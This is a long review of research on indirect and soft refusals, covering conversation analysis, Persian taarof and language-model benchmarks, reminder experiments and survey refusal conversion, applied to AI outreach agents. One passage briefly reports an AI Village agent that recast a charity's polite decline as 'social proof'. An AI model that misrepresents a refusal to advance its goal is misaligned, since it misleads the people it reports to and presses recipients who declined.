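Kitzinger and Frith used other researchers' recordings to argue that listeners understand such answers. In one, a speaker offers to teach someone to program and gets the reply, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved." The first speaker answers that it's really interesting, and would have no reason to start persuading unless he or she had heard a refusal. In another, someone invited to lunch says only "well, you're real sweet, hon," and a trailing "um", and the person inviting asks whether the other has something else on. The 1990 list treats a compliment as something that only accompanies a refusal, but here it was enough by itself. Kitzinger and Frith conclude that people routinely understand "maybe later" as a no.

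The study has clear limits. The women talked about refusals but weren't recorded refusing, and the recordings came from non-sexual situations. *Reputations, relationships and refusing sex* (1999), which apparently draws on the same focus groups, describes the participants as white, heterosexual volunteers. With no men in the groups, Kitzinger and Frith could only argue that men understand indirect refusals too. O'Byrne and colleagues (2006) later ran two focus groups with young men and concluded that they do. But two groups is a small sample, and men discussing refusals calmly with a researcher aren't in the situation where the alleged misunderstandings happen.

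For outreach, the larger problem is that recognising a refusal doesn't tell you whether it is firm. The woman who had promised Carol her Saturday might have been free the week after. Kitzinger and Frith acknowledge in a note that conversation analysts can't know what a speaker intended, only how the other person reacted. Their evidence is good reason to count "thanks for thinking of me" as a refusal of this invitation, but it doesn't provide a value for *p*.

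The recordings give some support for following up after a refusal. People who hear a refusal coming often improve the offer straight away. For example, someone who invites two guests to stay hears a pause and adds that there is plenty of room, which is considerate if space was the problem. Characters in Reichl's comedies tried again after a first refusal in about a third of the exchanges from the earlier period and three-quarters of those from the later one, though comedies may overstate persistence because their plots depend on it. But these second attempts come within moments, during the same conversation, whereas an email three months later restarts a conversation that had ended.

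### Misunderstanding, or unwillingness to accept

Much of the rape-prevention advice that Kitzinger and Frith criticised assumed that men persist because they have misunderstood, so it told women to say no clearly and without excuses. One guide from 1994 warned that "Not now, can't we wait?" could sound like a request for more urging. Kitzinger and Frith reply that men use and understand indirect refusals everywhere else in their lives, so a man who says "she didn't actually say no" is making a self-serving excuse. They think some men persist because they don't like the refusals they hear. If so, clearer wording won't help, and insisting on the word "no" makes things worse by suggesting that any other refusal is open to doubt.

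Their case against the excuse is strong, because it would be odd if people who understood "we promised Carol" became unable to understand "I'm not ready yet" on a date. Their claim about motives has weaker support. They cite male students at a Canadian university who answered a "no means no" campaign with violent slogans, and a study in which 16-year-old boys described aggressive reactions to a girl's refusal. These examples show that some men are hostile to refusals they have understood, but not how many of the men who persist are like that.

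In surveys also cited by Kitzinger and Frith, about 40% of American female undergraduates said they had told a date they didn't want sex when they intended to have it. Someone could use this finding to defend the misunderstanding theory, but it counts women rather than refusals, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a particular no is to be insincere. Given the harm of being wrong, it would hardly justify going ahead on the guess that a no was insincere.

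Between these two possibilities is a third: the sender may understand that the researcher has declined but overrate the chance that she will change her mind. People who make requests may also misjudge how hard it is to say no. The researcher receives the same unwanted email whichever explanation is true, but the remedies differ. Clearer replies help only if the sender misunderstood. An optimistic sender needs a better estimate of *p*, and one that doesn't accept refusals needs a limit that its own reasoning can't override.

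A developer can test whether an AI agent misreads refusals because it misunderstands polite wording or because the user's goal biases it. They could show the model a reply without telling it what the user wants, ask how likely the writer is to welcome another message, and then repeat the test with the user's goal included. If the estimate rises, the goal has biased the reading. The AI Village agent that turned Heifer International's rejection into "social proof" had already noted that the charity "politely declined", so a better grasp of polite English probably wouldn't have helped.

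### From intimate talk to business email

Kitzinger and Frith's findings about the language of sexual refusal can also apply to outreach, such as an invitation to speak at a conference, but the threshold for stopping need not be the same because the harms differ. When a wrong guess can end in sexual assault, even a small chance that someone is refusing is almost always reason enough to stop. One more email about a conference is a minor nuisance to most people.

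People may also word refusals differently in email than in person. Someone writing to a stranger has time to find a tactful way to say no for good, and she won't have to see his disappointment, so she can easily write "I don't speak at small events." If she writes "hectic this quarter" instead, she may well mean that she is busy only for now. If so, a vague email is better evidence of a soft refusal than a vague answer in person. But email also makes it easy to reuse a polite reply. If she sends the same two sentences to everyone who invites her, the organizer can't tell from her wording what she thinks of this conference.

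Putting the salesperson off is a normal way to resist a sales call, even at work. Humă and Stokoe (2023), in *Resistance in business-to-business "cold" sales calls*, transcribed 159 calls in which salespeople tried to get an appointment with a business. The people they rang used two tactics, "blocks" and "stalls", to end the call or put off fixing a date. The study analyses how people resisted during the call, so it doesn't establish who would have welcomed a later one. Learning that requires contacting refusers again or asking them what they meant, as survey organisations have done when checking whether interviewers can tell hard refusals from soft ones.

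### Refusals that people are meant to press

In some settings a polite person is supposed to ignore the first no. The best-studied case is *taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which a guest turns down tea she would like and the host insists. If the host took the first refusal literally, the guest would go without tea and the host might seem ungenerous.

Taarof, Persian ritual courtesy, fits poorly with Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, which classes offers as a threat to the hearer's freedom. Koutlaki recorded about 60 Persian speakers in Tehran, interviewed others, and recorded five Iranian families in London. She argues that offers, and the thanks often used to decline them, raise the standing of both people because they show respect for shared rules. Researchers working on Chinese, Japanese and Igbo have similarly objected that the theory wrongly generalizes from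 Western individualism to all people.

Language models have trouble with taarof. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 role-play scenarios about everyday situations such as gifts, invitations and bills. Persian custom calls for taarof in 70% of them, and in the rest it would be out of place. In one scenario, a taxi driver tells a passenger, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a Llama 3 model further trained on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each answer met the researchers' written expectation, and it agreed with human judgement on 94% of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios.

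| Who answered | Correct where custom calls for taarof | Correct where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| 11 non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| 11 heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom. Prompting in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score on the taarof scenarios from 36.6% to 68.6%, so some of the missing knowledge was already in the model but unused. Further training raised Llama 3's score on test scenarios from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. All five models date from 2024, so the original scores may be a poor guide to how current models perform.

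In many of the benchmark's scenarios, the model has to make the ritual refusal itself, for example by turning down coffee from its boss, rather than read someone else's. Each scenario lasts a single turn, so no model has to decide whether to insist a second or third time.

Still, it shows that a default that suits one culture can fail badly in another. In one scenario, a guest has declined chocolate a couple of times and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." By Persian custom, the guest should now accept a piece out of respect, even without meaning to eat it. One non-Iranian participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" An agent that always stopped after the first no would fail the Iranian guest, but one that had learned to insist would offend the non-Iranian participant.

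Taarof is a reason to doubt any universal reading of refusals, but a poor reason for an outreach agent to insist. It mostly concerns offers that benefit the person refusing, and nearly all of Koutlaki's speakers knew one another, whereas outreach mostly consists of requests from strangers. An invitation to speak falls somewhere in between because it is both an honour and a request. The agent also doesn't know which customs a recipient follows. A Persian surname is weak evidence, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues warn against adapting to people based on demographic assumptions. A clarifying question wouldn't always solve the problem, because someone who declines out of ritual modesty may answer, "Please don't go to any trouble," and the agent still wouldn't know whether the refusal was sincere. A local colleague of the organiser's would probably be more help.

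### Language models' own refusals

Language models usually refuse far more plainly than people do. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the replies with a scheme based partly on the 1990 list. The models declined in writing 77% of the time. About 90% of these refusals were explicit, and none of the models hedged as a person does with "I'm not sure I can". Only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the no. In early 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 they did so in 4% at most.

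Another model, GPT-5.5, did the sorting. It matched human coders well on whether a refusal was explicit, but the coders found no hedges in the 77 refusals checked, so how reliably it detects them is unknown. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, found a hedge in one of the same replies, so "no hedging" is best read as "hardly any hedging".

The study doesn't test whether models that refuse this bluntly can recognise an indirect refusal. Plenty of blunt people can, and language models were trained on an enormous number of polite human refusals. The requests were also unusual. A request for help with a violent crime should get a plain no, and a model has no need to stay on good terms with the person asking, as the researcher might with the organiser. At most, the results are a reason not to use models' own refusals as examples when training or testing an outreach agent, because those refusals contain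 so little of the ambiguity the agent will meet.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Gohari Sadr and colleagues measured whether a model can tell a firm refusal from a soft one in outreach. A useful test would use real replies to real invitations. Soon after each reply, researchers would privately ask the writer whether another message would be welcome, then test whether a model could predict the answer from the invitation and reply alone. Labels from outside readers wouldn't be enough, because those readers would also have to guess what the writer wanted.

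Models taking the test should also give probabilities. Suppose 70% of the refusals in it are firm. A model that calls every refusal firm scores 70% without reading any of them, and a model that gives the right *p* for each reply might score only a little higher. Only the second model would help an agent decide whether to stop, ask or write again.

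## Experiments on second requests and reminders

Researchers can also learn how people take a second message by sending one and seeing what they do. Psychologists have asked people for a second favour just after they refused the first, and economists have sent charity donors a reminder and counted how many gave and how many left the mailing list. These experiments record behaviour, so nobody has to interpret a polite email, but they don't directly show whether people were glad to hear from the sender again.

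### Asking again after a no

Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, had 19 Stanford students ask strangers for two favours. Each student stopped 15 people walking towards the campus post office and asked them to fill in a one-page questionnaire. Whatever the answer, the student then asked them to post a letter, which took them at most 50 yards out of their way. A separate group of 82 adults had rated the two favours as about equally small.

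Before setting out, the students predicted that 34% of people would fill in the questionnaire, and 33% did. They predicted that 18% of those who refused it would agree to post the letter, but 43% agreed. About 190 of the 285 strangers refused the questionnaire, and about 80 of those then agreed to post the letter.

The students clearly read too much into the first no. The paper also suggests that refusing once may make people more likely to agree the next time, because 43% is higher than 33%. This is less convincing because no comparison group was asked only to post a letter. That may have been the easier favour for someone already heading to the post office, or for someone late for a class who could carry an envelope but had no time for a questionnaire.

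The other three studies used imagined or remembered favours. In the first, 178 adults imagined either asking for a favour or being asked for one, with the request refused and a second request of similar size following. They rated how the refusal would affect the second answer, from 1 (more likely to say yes) to 7 (more likely to say no). Askers averaged 4.33 and potential helpers 2.96. In the third study, 101 adults recalled a real favour that someone had granted or refused. In the fourth, 116 adults imagined two large favours, putting someone up for a weekend and then helping them move house. The table shows both studies' average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely the helper was to agree to the second favour and how uncomfortable it would be to refuse.

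| Second request | Likely to agree: askers | Likely to agree: helpers | Discomfort of refusing: askers | Discomfort of refusing: helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered favour, after a no | 2.96 | 4.73 | 2.72 | 4.21 |
| Remembered favour, after a yes | 5.94 | 5.84 | 4.96 | 4.89 |
| Large favour, after a no | 3.46 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 4.82 |
| Large favour, after a yes | 4.85 | 4.98 | 3.90 | 3.86 |

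Askers and helpers made similar predictions about a second request after a yes, but after a no the askers were much more pessimistic. Newark and colleagues attribute this gap to how each side treated the discomfort of refusing again. Helpers who expected to feel it also expected to agree, while askers paid little attention to it and judged by how helpful the other person seemed. In the fourth study, askers rated the helpfulness of someone who had refused them at 4.1 out of 7, while people who imagined refusing rated their own at 5.77.

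The discomfort explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational and comes from questionnaires. Nobody asked the strangers at Stanford why they took the letter. The table also gives only mixed support for the idea that a second refusal is harder than a first. Helpers expected more discomfort after a no than after a yes when the favours were large, but less when they recalled favours of their own.

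Newark told Krakovsky (2013), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that "even helpful people refuse to help sometimes", often because of circumstances. That is a fair reading of the experiment. His claim that people may avoid asking those most likely to help them goes too far, because in both studies in the table, helpers who had previously said yes thought themselves at least as likely to agree again as those who had said no.

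For outreach, the biggest limitation is that the second request was always for a different favour, as when an organiser hears "hectic this quarter" and asks the researcher to suggest another speaker. Newark and colleagues warn that asking for nearly the same thing again may seem rude, and rudeness makes it easier to refuse. They also leave open whether askers predict better when the person refusing gives a reason or offers to help another time, as often happens in ambiguous refusals.

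In a newer experiment, described in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) did repeat the same question. They let people in a laboratory change their real organ donor status and found that asking them to reconsider increased registrations. Everyone in the study had already faced the question, and many unregistered people said yes this time, according to WWNO (2015), a radio station that interviewed Kessler about the research in Massachusetts. Participants could also take themselves off the register. This shows that an earlier failure to say yes need not be final, even when the request is identical. But some participants may never have made a considered choice the first time, and declining to tick a box doesn't involve turning down a particular person.

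### What a second yes is worth

If people agree partly because refusing twice is awkward, their yes doesn't prove that they welcomed the second request. Suppose 100 people give an organiser an ambiguous refusal and he invites them all again. If 43 agree, he might put *p*, the probability that a refusal was soft, at 0.43. In the main example from the decision-theory section, the agent should then ask a clarifying question. But suppose that 13 of the 43 had meant their no to last and gave in out of embarrassment, and that the 57 who refused again had also meant it the first time. The true *p* is 0.30, and the agent should have stopped. (The split is invented.)

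The acceptance rate can also underestimate *p*, because someone may not mind being asked again and still decline, as the researcher might if she were busy next quarter too. Reluctant acceptances are more misleading, because the follow-up was wrong but the agent records it as a success. The organiser may only discover the problem when a speaker cancels a week before the event, and he may never connect the cancellation with how he got her to agree.

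Research on dating gives more direct evidence that people say yes to spare someone's feelings. Medical Xpress' *Study finds that rejecting unsuitable suitors is easier said than done* (2014) describes experiments by Samantha Joel in which people chose whether to meet an unsuitable date. They were more likely to say no when the choice was hypothetical than when they believed the other person was real and available. Joel found it remarkable how much they cared about the feelings of people they hadn't met.

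Her finding also makes the questionnaire results from Newark and colleagues harder to interpret. If people overestimate how readily they would turn someone down, helpers who imagined a second request may have underestimated how often they would give in.

### Unwanted romantic advances

*Rejecting Unwanted Romantic Advances Is More Difficult Than Suitors Realize* (Bohns and DeVincent, 2018) reports two preregistered studies of unrequited advances. People who made the advances underestimated how uncomfortable it was for the other person to reject them, and how much that discomfort affected the other person's behaviour, at work and elsewhere. A survey of graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed this pattern.

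In an essay on dating, Bohns drew practical advice from the research. She suggests that many people, men in particular, are comfortable making an advance when they are too uncertain whether the other person is interested, and that everyone should try harder to find out first. She doesn't think people need to be completely sure of the answer before asking someone out.

Her earlier work with Newark seems to encourage people to ask more, and this work to ask less. The two are compatible because in both cases people who ask for something don't appreciate how hard it is to refuse. They therefore underestimate both their chances of getting a yes and the trouble they cause by asking. The stranger who takes the letter may pleasantly surprise the student and still wish the student had left him alone.

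The consequences are very different, though. Posting a letter takes a minute, and most people forget about it. A graduate student who turns down someone in her laboratory may have to work beside him for years. So the same mistake can lead people to ask too rarely for small favours and too readily for dates. In the terms used earlier, Newark and colleagues give a reason to raise the estimate of how many people will agree, while Bohns and DeVincent give a reason to raise *H*, the cost of a wrong follow-up.

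### From a conversation to an inbox

Much of the pressure in the Stanford experiment came from a student standing there waiting for an answer. The researcher can leave an email unanswered, or write her refusal when nobody is watching. A second invitation by email should therefore get fewer yeses than a second request in person, and each yes should be better evidence that she wants to speak.

A written request can still put pressure on the person who receives it. Joel's participants were reluctant to reject people they hadn't met but expected to meet. A researcher in a small field may expect to meet the organiser at the next conference, so she may find his second email harder to refuse than one from a software company. The pressure is greater still if the sender has power over her, as a funder or a possible employer would, and the evidence on advances at work applies best to outreach of this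 kind. An agent that writes on behalf of someone with such power should be more suspicious of a late yes, and should need a better reason to send the second message at all.

None of the senders in these studies was an AI. If the researcher knows that software wrote the second invitation, she may feel little guilt about ignoring it, so she would be less likely to say yes but more likely to mean it if she did. But if the email carries the organiser's name and she thinks he wrote it, she may feel the usual obligation to him even though he spent no time on it. He would then benefit from her discomfort without facing the embarrassment that makes people hesitate before asking twice.

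### One reminder to 17,391 donors

The best-known experiment on the harm done by reminders is Damgaard and Gravert's *The hidden costs of nudging* (2016), run with DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity. In May 2013, the charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money for poor children in Africa. An anonymous donor promised to add 10 kroner, about $1.80, for each person who gave within ten days. A random half were assigned to get a reminder a week later unless they had donated or unsubscribed by then. The reminder contained no new information.

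| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Past donors in the group | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Donated | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The group with the reminder had 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribers, so the charity lost about eight subscribers for each donor it gained. The effect on unsubscribing is far too large to attribute to chance. The effect on giving is less certain. If the reminder had no effect on giving, a difference this large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.066). By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 33 extra donors, so the charity may have lost as few as four subscribers for each donor it gained, or it may have lost them without gaining any donors.

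Gravert's own article for a general audience, "The Hidden Costs of Reminders" in *Behavioral Scientist*, says the reminder increased donations by 66%. The counts show a 53% increase, and the higher figure probably comes from rounding the rates to 0.5% and 0.3% before comparing them.

The 132 people who unsubscribed may not all have done so because the reminder annoyed them. It also gave them a second unsubscribe button, and some may have already wanted to leave and would have done so at the next newsletter. But most people who dislike an email delete it, so the unsubscribe count leaves out many of the people the reminder annoyed.

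Most of these donors had ignored one email, and none had refused a request. A reminder can help someone who missed or forgot the first message. The researcher who wrote "hectic this quarter" has read her invitation and answered it, so a second one can help her only if her circumstances or her mind have changed. She also never joined a mailing list, whereas the donors had given the charity their addresses and money. For both reasons, a follow-up to an ambiguous refusal might do more harm per message than this reminder did. It might also do more good, since far more than one in 200 people who send a friendly "not right now" may want the invitation.

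### The price of an unwanted email

Damgaard and Gravert tried to measure the annoyance that unsubscribe rates don't capture. In their model, a donor who receives an email compares the annoyance of future emails with the chance that one will arrive when she feels like giving, and unsubscribes if the annoyance is greater. They used past donations to estimate how often people felt generous and how much satisfaction they got from giving. Then they looked for the level of annoyance that would make about 0.5% of people unsubscribe after an email, the rate in a later experiment with the same charity.

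Damgaard and Gravert estimated that each email annoyed donors by the equivalent of 12.95 kroner, or $2.35, assuming that donors look a year ahead. An average Danish worker earned that in about three minutes. The researchers call it the cost of a reminder, but the figure comes from the charity's regular monthly appeal, because their model treats every email as a reminder to give and assumes that all emails are equally annoying. The model also assumes that people who stay on the list have weighed up the alternatives. Someone who never thinks about unsubscribing may find the emails much more annoying than the estimate suggests, or hardly notice them.

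The 2016 paper put the charity's net gain at $0.18 per person contacted, after subtracting the donations it would lose from people who unsubscribed. That result changed before publication, and according to the abstract of the journal article, Damgaard and Gravert (2018), the charity may lose overall. Damgaard (2020), *A decade of nudging*, gives the article's revised figures. The table compares the two versions in kroner per person. The charity's range comes from discounting future donations at either 2% or 10% a year.

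| | 2016 working paper | 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient who doesn't donate | −12.95 | −12.95 |
| Recipient who donates | +722.69 | +1,191.02 |
| Average recipient | −1.69 | +1.50 |
| Charity, including future losses | +0.25 to +1.00 | −2.19 to +1.33 |

The $2.35 estimate held up, but the $0.18 estimate did not, and the effect on the average recipient changed from a loss to a gain. The threshold formula from the decision-theory section helps explain how a small change in the estimates could reverse the result. On the 2016 figures, an email does recipients more good than harm if more than 1.76% of them donate, and 1.53% did. On the 2018 figures, the threshold is 1.08%, and the averages imply that about 1.2% donated.

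In both versions, the email left more than 98% of recipients worse off, and the satisfaction of a few donors offset most or all of that loss. That satisfaction is the least certain part of the calculation because it is based on assumptions about how much people enjoy giving. It is also a benefit to recipients, whereas the main benefit of most outreach goes to the user, so an agent can't defend its follow-ups by pointing to an average like this one.

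The estimate gives a rough idea of *H* for a mild case, but it doesn't show how much less a clarifying question would bother people, since the model treats every email as equally bothersome. The case for asking depends on that difference. A message that asks only whether to stay in touch may be nearly as bad as an invitation if the harm comes mostly from the interruption, but it should be much easier to take if the harm comes mostly from the pressure to agree.

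The reasons people gave for unsubscribing from a later appeal provide some hints about this. More people chose dislike of being asked directly as their reason than chose too many emails, and several wrote comments such as "I give when I can, but not when you ask". A clarifying question that makes no request might suit them better. But only 259 people unsubscribed that time, and those who complained about the number of emails would presumably count a clarifying question as one more email.

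### Promising fewer messages

In July 2015, Damgaard and Gravert ran a second experiment with about 43,500 past donors. Everyone got the same appeal for a shop selling surplus food, except for a short note at the end. The control group read that the charity normally wrote once a month. A second group read that it would send only one email in the next three months. A third read that the next email would come with a special offer, in which a partner would pay for a child's meal each time a subscriber donated.

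The promise of fewer emails cut unsubscribing from 0.49% to 0.30%, or from 71 people to 44. The special offer cut it to 0.36%, but that effect disappeared when the analysis adjusted for donors' characteristics. Neither note changed how many people gave. People seem to unsubscribe partly because of the messages they expect, so a sender can make a follow-up less annoying by saying it is the last one.

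The benefit may not last. About a month later, the charity sent all three groups another appeal, and 90 people in the fewer-emails group unsubscribed, against 70 in the control group. Over both rounds, the totals were 134 and 141. The difference in the second round could be chance, but the totals suggest that the promise mostly delayed unsubscribing. An outreach agent that writes "this is my last message" would avoid this problem if it then sent nothing more, because there would be no later email to prompt people to unsubscribe. But agents have forgotten other instructions, and one that forgot this promise would not avoid the problem.

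Gravert and Ter Meer (2022) registered a trial, *Annoyance costs of reminders*, to check the unsubscribing result in a different setting. The trial would cover about 15,300 people who had signed up for All of Us, an American health research programme, but hadn't finished the consent form. They would get up to ten reminders over 45 days, with different information about when to expect them. The registry entry was last updated in December 2022 and gives no results.

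### When the reminders keep coming

According to Damgaard, the Smithsonian Institution, an American museum group, sent members up to eight reminders to renew, stopping once a member renewed. The first brought a response from 23.2%, and later ones had much lower response rates. The people still receiving the seventh or eighth reminder were mostly those who had seen the earlier ones and decided not to act. An agent that kept writing to people who hadn't accepted would likewise end up writing mostly to people who had already decided not to.

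The Smithsonian data also suggest that a late yes can be worth less to the sender. For each extra round of reminders a member needed before renewing, their additional gifts in the following year were about $0.70 lower. The analysis compared different years for the same member, so the difference isn't just due to less generous people renewing late. But it wasn't an experiment, and the effect halved and lost statistical significance once the analysis also accounted for how many reminders the member needed in the second year. Members may have been punishing the museum for pestering them, or they may have been losing interest.

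Some companies stop sending reminders without being asked. Gravert describes how Duolingo, a language-learning app, tells users who haven't practised for five days, "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now." It then writes much less often, or waits for the user to come back. Users don't have to do anything to make the reminders stop.

Other people want more reminders. In a field experiment with over 4,000 pregnant women in South Africa, Barron, Damgaard and Gravert found extremely strong demand for reminders about medical care (*When do Reminders work?*). The women stood to benefit from the treatment themselves, while the researcher would mainly be doing the organiser a favour. But if she writes "please ask me again in January", she has requested a reminder, and the agent would be wrong to treat a January message as pestering.

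## Survey fieldwork: what happens when refusers are approached again

Survey organisations have recorded for decades what happens when they go back to people who said no, whereas the charity and the museum in the last section mostly wrote again to people who had never answered. Dutwin and colleagues credit the distinction between hard and soft refusals to work published in 1953. A conference organiser can replace a speaker who declines, but a survey that replaces refusers with more willing people may end up with a sample that no longer resembles the population. Researchers therefore count refusals carefully, and many try *refusal conversion*, which means going back to refusers to try to persuade them.

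### From the first no to the second call

Most of the research concerns telephone surveys. When someone declines, the interviewer gives the case a temporary code. In some organisations, the interviewer also fills in a form with the person's apparent age and sex, how strongly they refused and any reason they gave. If the organisation tries again, it usually gives the case to a more experienced interviewer, who can read the form first. If the first call interrupted dinner, for example, the new interviewer might apologise and ask whether now is better. Waiting a week seems to help. At one university survey centre, attempts made within six days did worst, and a randomised test elsewhere found almost no difference between waiting one, two or three weeks.

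Dutwin and colleagues explain the temporary codes of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) roughly as follows.

| Code | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.112a: soft refusal, chosen person | The person declines without seeming adamant ("I'm feeding the baby right now") | Prime candidate for another try |
| 2.112b: hard refusal, chosen person | The person declines adamantly | No further contact |
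| 2.111a: soft refusal, other person | Someone who may not be the chosen person declines for now | Good candidate for another try |
| 2.111b: hard refusal, other person | Someone who may not be the chosen person declines adamantly | Some researchers try again, in case the survey selects a different household member |
| 2.121: break-off in the introduction | The person ends the call before the interviewer knows whether the household is eligible | Many researchers call back to find out |
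| 2.122: break-off during the interview | The person stops partway through | Counts as a refusal unless they finish later or have already answered enough |

Anyone who asks for no more contact goes on a do-not-contact list. Dutwin and colleagues think these people probably expect their request to cover every study the organisation runs, which suggests that an agent shouldn't keep a separate list for each campaign.

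When someone politely puts the interviewer off, for example by saying she is too busy and suggesting Thursday, the task force says the interviewer should record a request for a later call, even though the person may be refusing. An interviewer who suspects a refusal should note the suspicion and the grounds for it in the case history. An outreach agent could likewise record what the recipient wrote separately from what the agent suspects, so that the organiser can compare the two.

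By these codes, "Things are hectic this quarter" is a soft refusal, because being busy is a temporary reason. But Dutwin and colleagues also advise organisations to leave people alone when a refusal is ambiguous, to avoid upsetting them. They add that it may be right to treat a refusal as final if the chosen person declined after hearing what the study was for, since that person is unlikely to change their mind. This could apply to the researcher, who is the person the organiser wanted and has read the invitation. An organiser could use the same document to justify either stopping or trying again.

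Many telephone refusals are much less informed than hers. Dutwin and Herrmann (2006), whose study the task force cites, found that as many as two-thirds of refusers hang up after saying no more than hello. A second call gives these people a chance to learn what they are declining, which is how the task force defends the practice to ethics boards. That argument doesn't apply to someone who has read an email and answered it.

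### How often a second approach succeeds

Dutwin and colleagues report that 10% to 30% of attempts to convert refusals in telephone surveys succeed. One study found that converting a refusal took almost five calls on average.

Surveys that follow the same people for years often do better when they approach refusers again. The Swiss Household Panel has interviewed households since 1999, mostly by telephone. Voorpostel (2019), in *Refusal conversion*, reports that the panel approaches about 80% of refusing households again. It leaves out households that refused in writing or by calling its hotline, and sometimes those that were clearly annoyed. Each year from 2005 to 2015, between 19% and 61% of the households it approached again completed the household questionnaire.

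Panel members have agreed to the interview before and know who is calling and what it involves, so a refusal is more likely to come from a bad week or an unpleasant interviewer than from an objection to surveys. A stranger who refuses may never have wanted to take part in any survey. However, Voorpostel notes that conversion worked better among people who had been in the panel for a shorter time.

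The Swiss percentages also include some households that had not recently refused. Dangubic and Voorpostel (2017), in *Refusal conversion in the Swiss Household Panel 1999-2015*, explain that in many years the second round also included households that the panel had failed to reach earlier and new households formed when someone moved out. The 61% comes from 2013, when the panel added a new sample, and the 19% from 2007, when it went back to households that had last taken part as long ago as 2000.

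A British experiment gives a cleaner estimate. *Evaluating the immediate and longer term impact of a refusal conversion strategy* (Calderwood, Plewis and colleagues, 2016) used the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows more than 19,000 children born in 2000 and 2001. In the study's fourth round, in 2008, 1,660 families refused. The researchers had randomly assigned about half of them to a second approach, usually a visit from a different interviewer. Interviewers went back to 610 families, leaving out hard refusals and a few other cases, and 139 (22.8%) gave at least one interview. Past participation mattered here too, as the second approach won back 20% of the refusers who had taken part in every earlier round they could, but only 11% of those who had missed one.

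If the organiser has no better guide to *p*, the probability that a refusal was soft, he could start from the telephone conversion rates of 0.1 to 0.3. Anywhere in that range, the agent in the decision-theory section's main example should stop, while the job seeker's agent, with much more at stake, should send a clarifying question. But a conversion rate is only a rough substitute for *p*, for the same reasons that the share of people who accept a second invitation is.

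The range is also optimistic because it describes refusals that organisations had already judged worth another try, and because much of the research behind it is old. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, the share of refusers who changed their minds fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 1979 and 2003, even though the survey began paying some of them.

### Which refusers change their minds

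Dutwin and Herrmann found that people who gave a changeable reason, such as being too busy or wanting more information, were easier to convert than people who said they had no interest, didn't do surveys or disliked the subject. More detailed figures come from the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 with about 10,000 adults and interviewed them every year. Burton, Laurie and Lynn (2004) followed its refusers from 1994 to 2002 in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Refusal Conversion Procedures on Longitudinal Surveys*. Staff rang those they thought worth another try and asked what the problem was. Anyone who still didn't want a visit could do a short telephone interview instead.

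| Recorded reason for refusing | Full interview after a second approach that year | Any interview after a second approach that year | Full interview the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful family situation | 11.1% | 41.9% | 27.5% |
| Too busy | 7.6% | 43.4% | 20.2% |
| Did not want to bother | 10.7% | 36.0% | 11.7% |
| Questions too personal | 3.0% | 27.2% | 10.6% |
| Survey a waste of time | 12.2% | 34.6% | 4.7% |

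The last column covers everyone who refused, while the other two cover only those whom staff approached again. "Any interview" includes short telephone interviews and interviews with another household member on the person's behalf. The 12.2% for people who called the survey a waste of time comes from only 49 cases.

When staff went back within the same year to people who had refused because they were busy, few gave a full interview, but many agreed to something shorter. A year later, these people were far more likely to give a full interview than those who hadn't wanted to bother. This suggests that many of them really had been short of time. In the researcher's case, it favours waiting until the quarter is over or asking for something smaller than a talk.

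Saying "too busy" was still fairly weak evidence of a soft refusal. Across almost 9,000 refusals, 13.7% of people gave a full interview the following year, compared with 20.2% of those who had said they were too busy. People who came back were about 1.6 times as likely as the others to have given this reason. If coming back is a fair sign of a soft refusal, "too busy" would raise an agent's *p* from 0.5 to about 0.61. In the main example, that is high enough to justify asking but well below the level that would justify sending another invitation. The true ratio could be somewhat different because the panel withdrew people it judged to be firm refusers, so they had no chance to return.

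Past refusals were more informative. Among refusers whom staff approached again, 13.6% of those who had given a full interview the year before gave another, compared with 4.0% of those who had also refused the year before while others in their household took part. An agent that has had one vague refusal from someone should take a second much more seriously, even if it is warmly worded.

### Judging firmness by tone

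Interviewers in Dutwin and Herrmann's study also rated how angry each refuser was, and the less angry refusers were no easier to convert. An agent that treats a friendly no as a soft one may therefore be misreading it.

The finding might not carry over fully to email. A second telephone call often reaches someone else in the household, who may know nothing about the first, whereas a researcher who refused by email will read the second invitation herself. If the survey organisation had also left out the angriest people, as many do, the remaining differences in anger may have been too small to matter. Interviewers do seem able to judge firmness from the refusal as a whole. Dutwin and colleagues cite evidence from Stoop and colleagues (2010) that interviewers can tell hard refusals from soft ones fairly reliably, and that the soft ones are easier to convert.

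Dutwin and colleagues are inconsistent about how to classify angry refusers. In one chapter they say it may be wrong to class someone as a hard refusal because of anger alone, since angry people may be no harder to convert. In another they treat anger as a clear sign of a hard refusal. Both views fit the decision model, because anger may be poor evidence about *p* but a second message to someone already angry probably does more harm, which raises *H*, the harm from a wrong follow-up. An agent should therefore be more cautious after a hostile reply, without taking kindness as a reason to be bolder.

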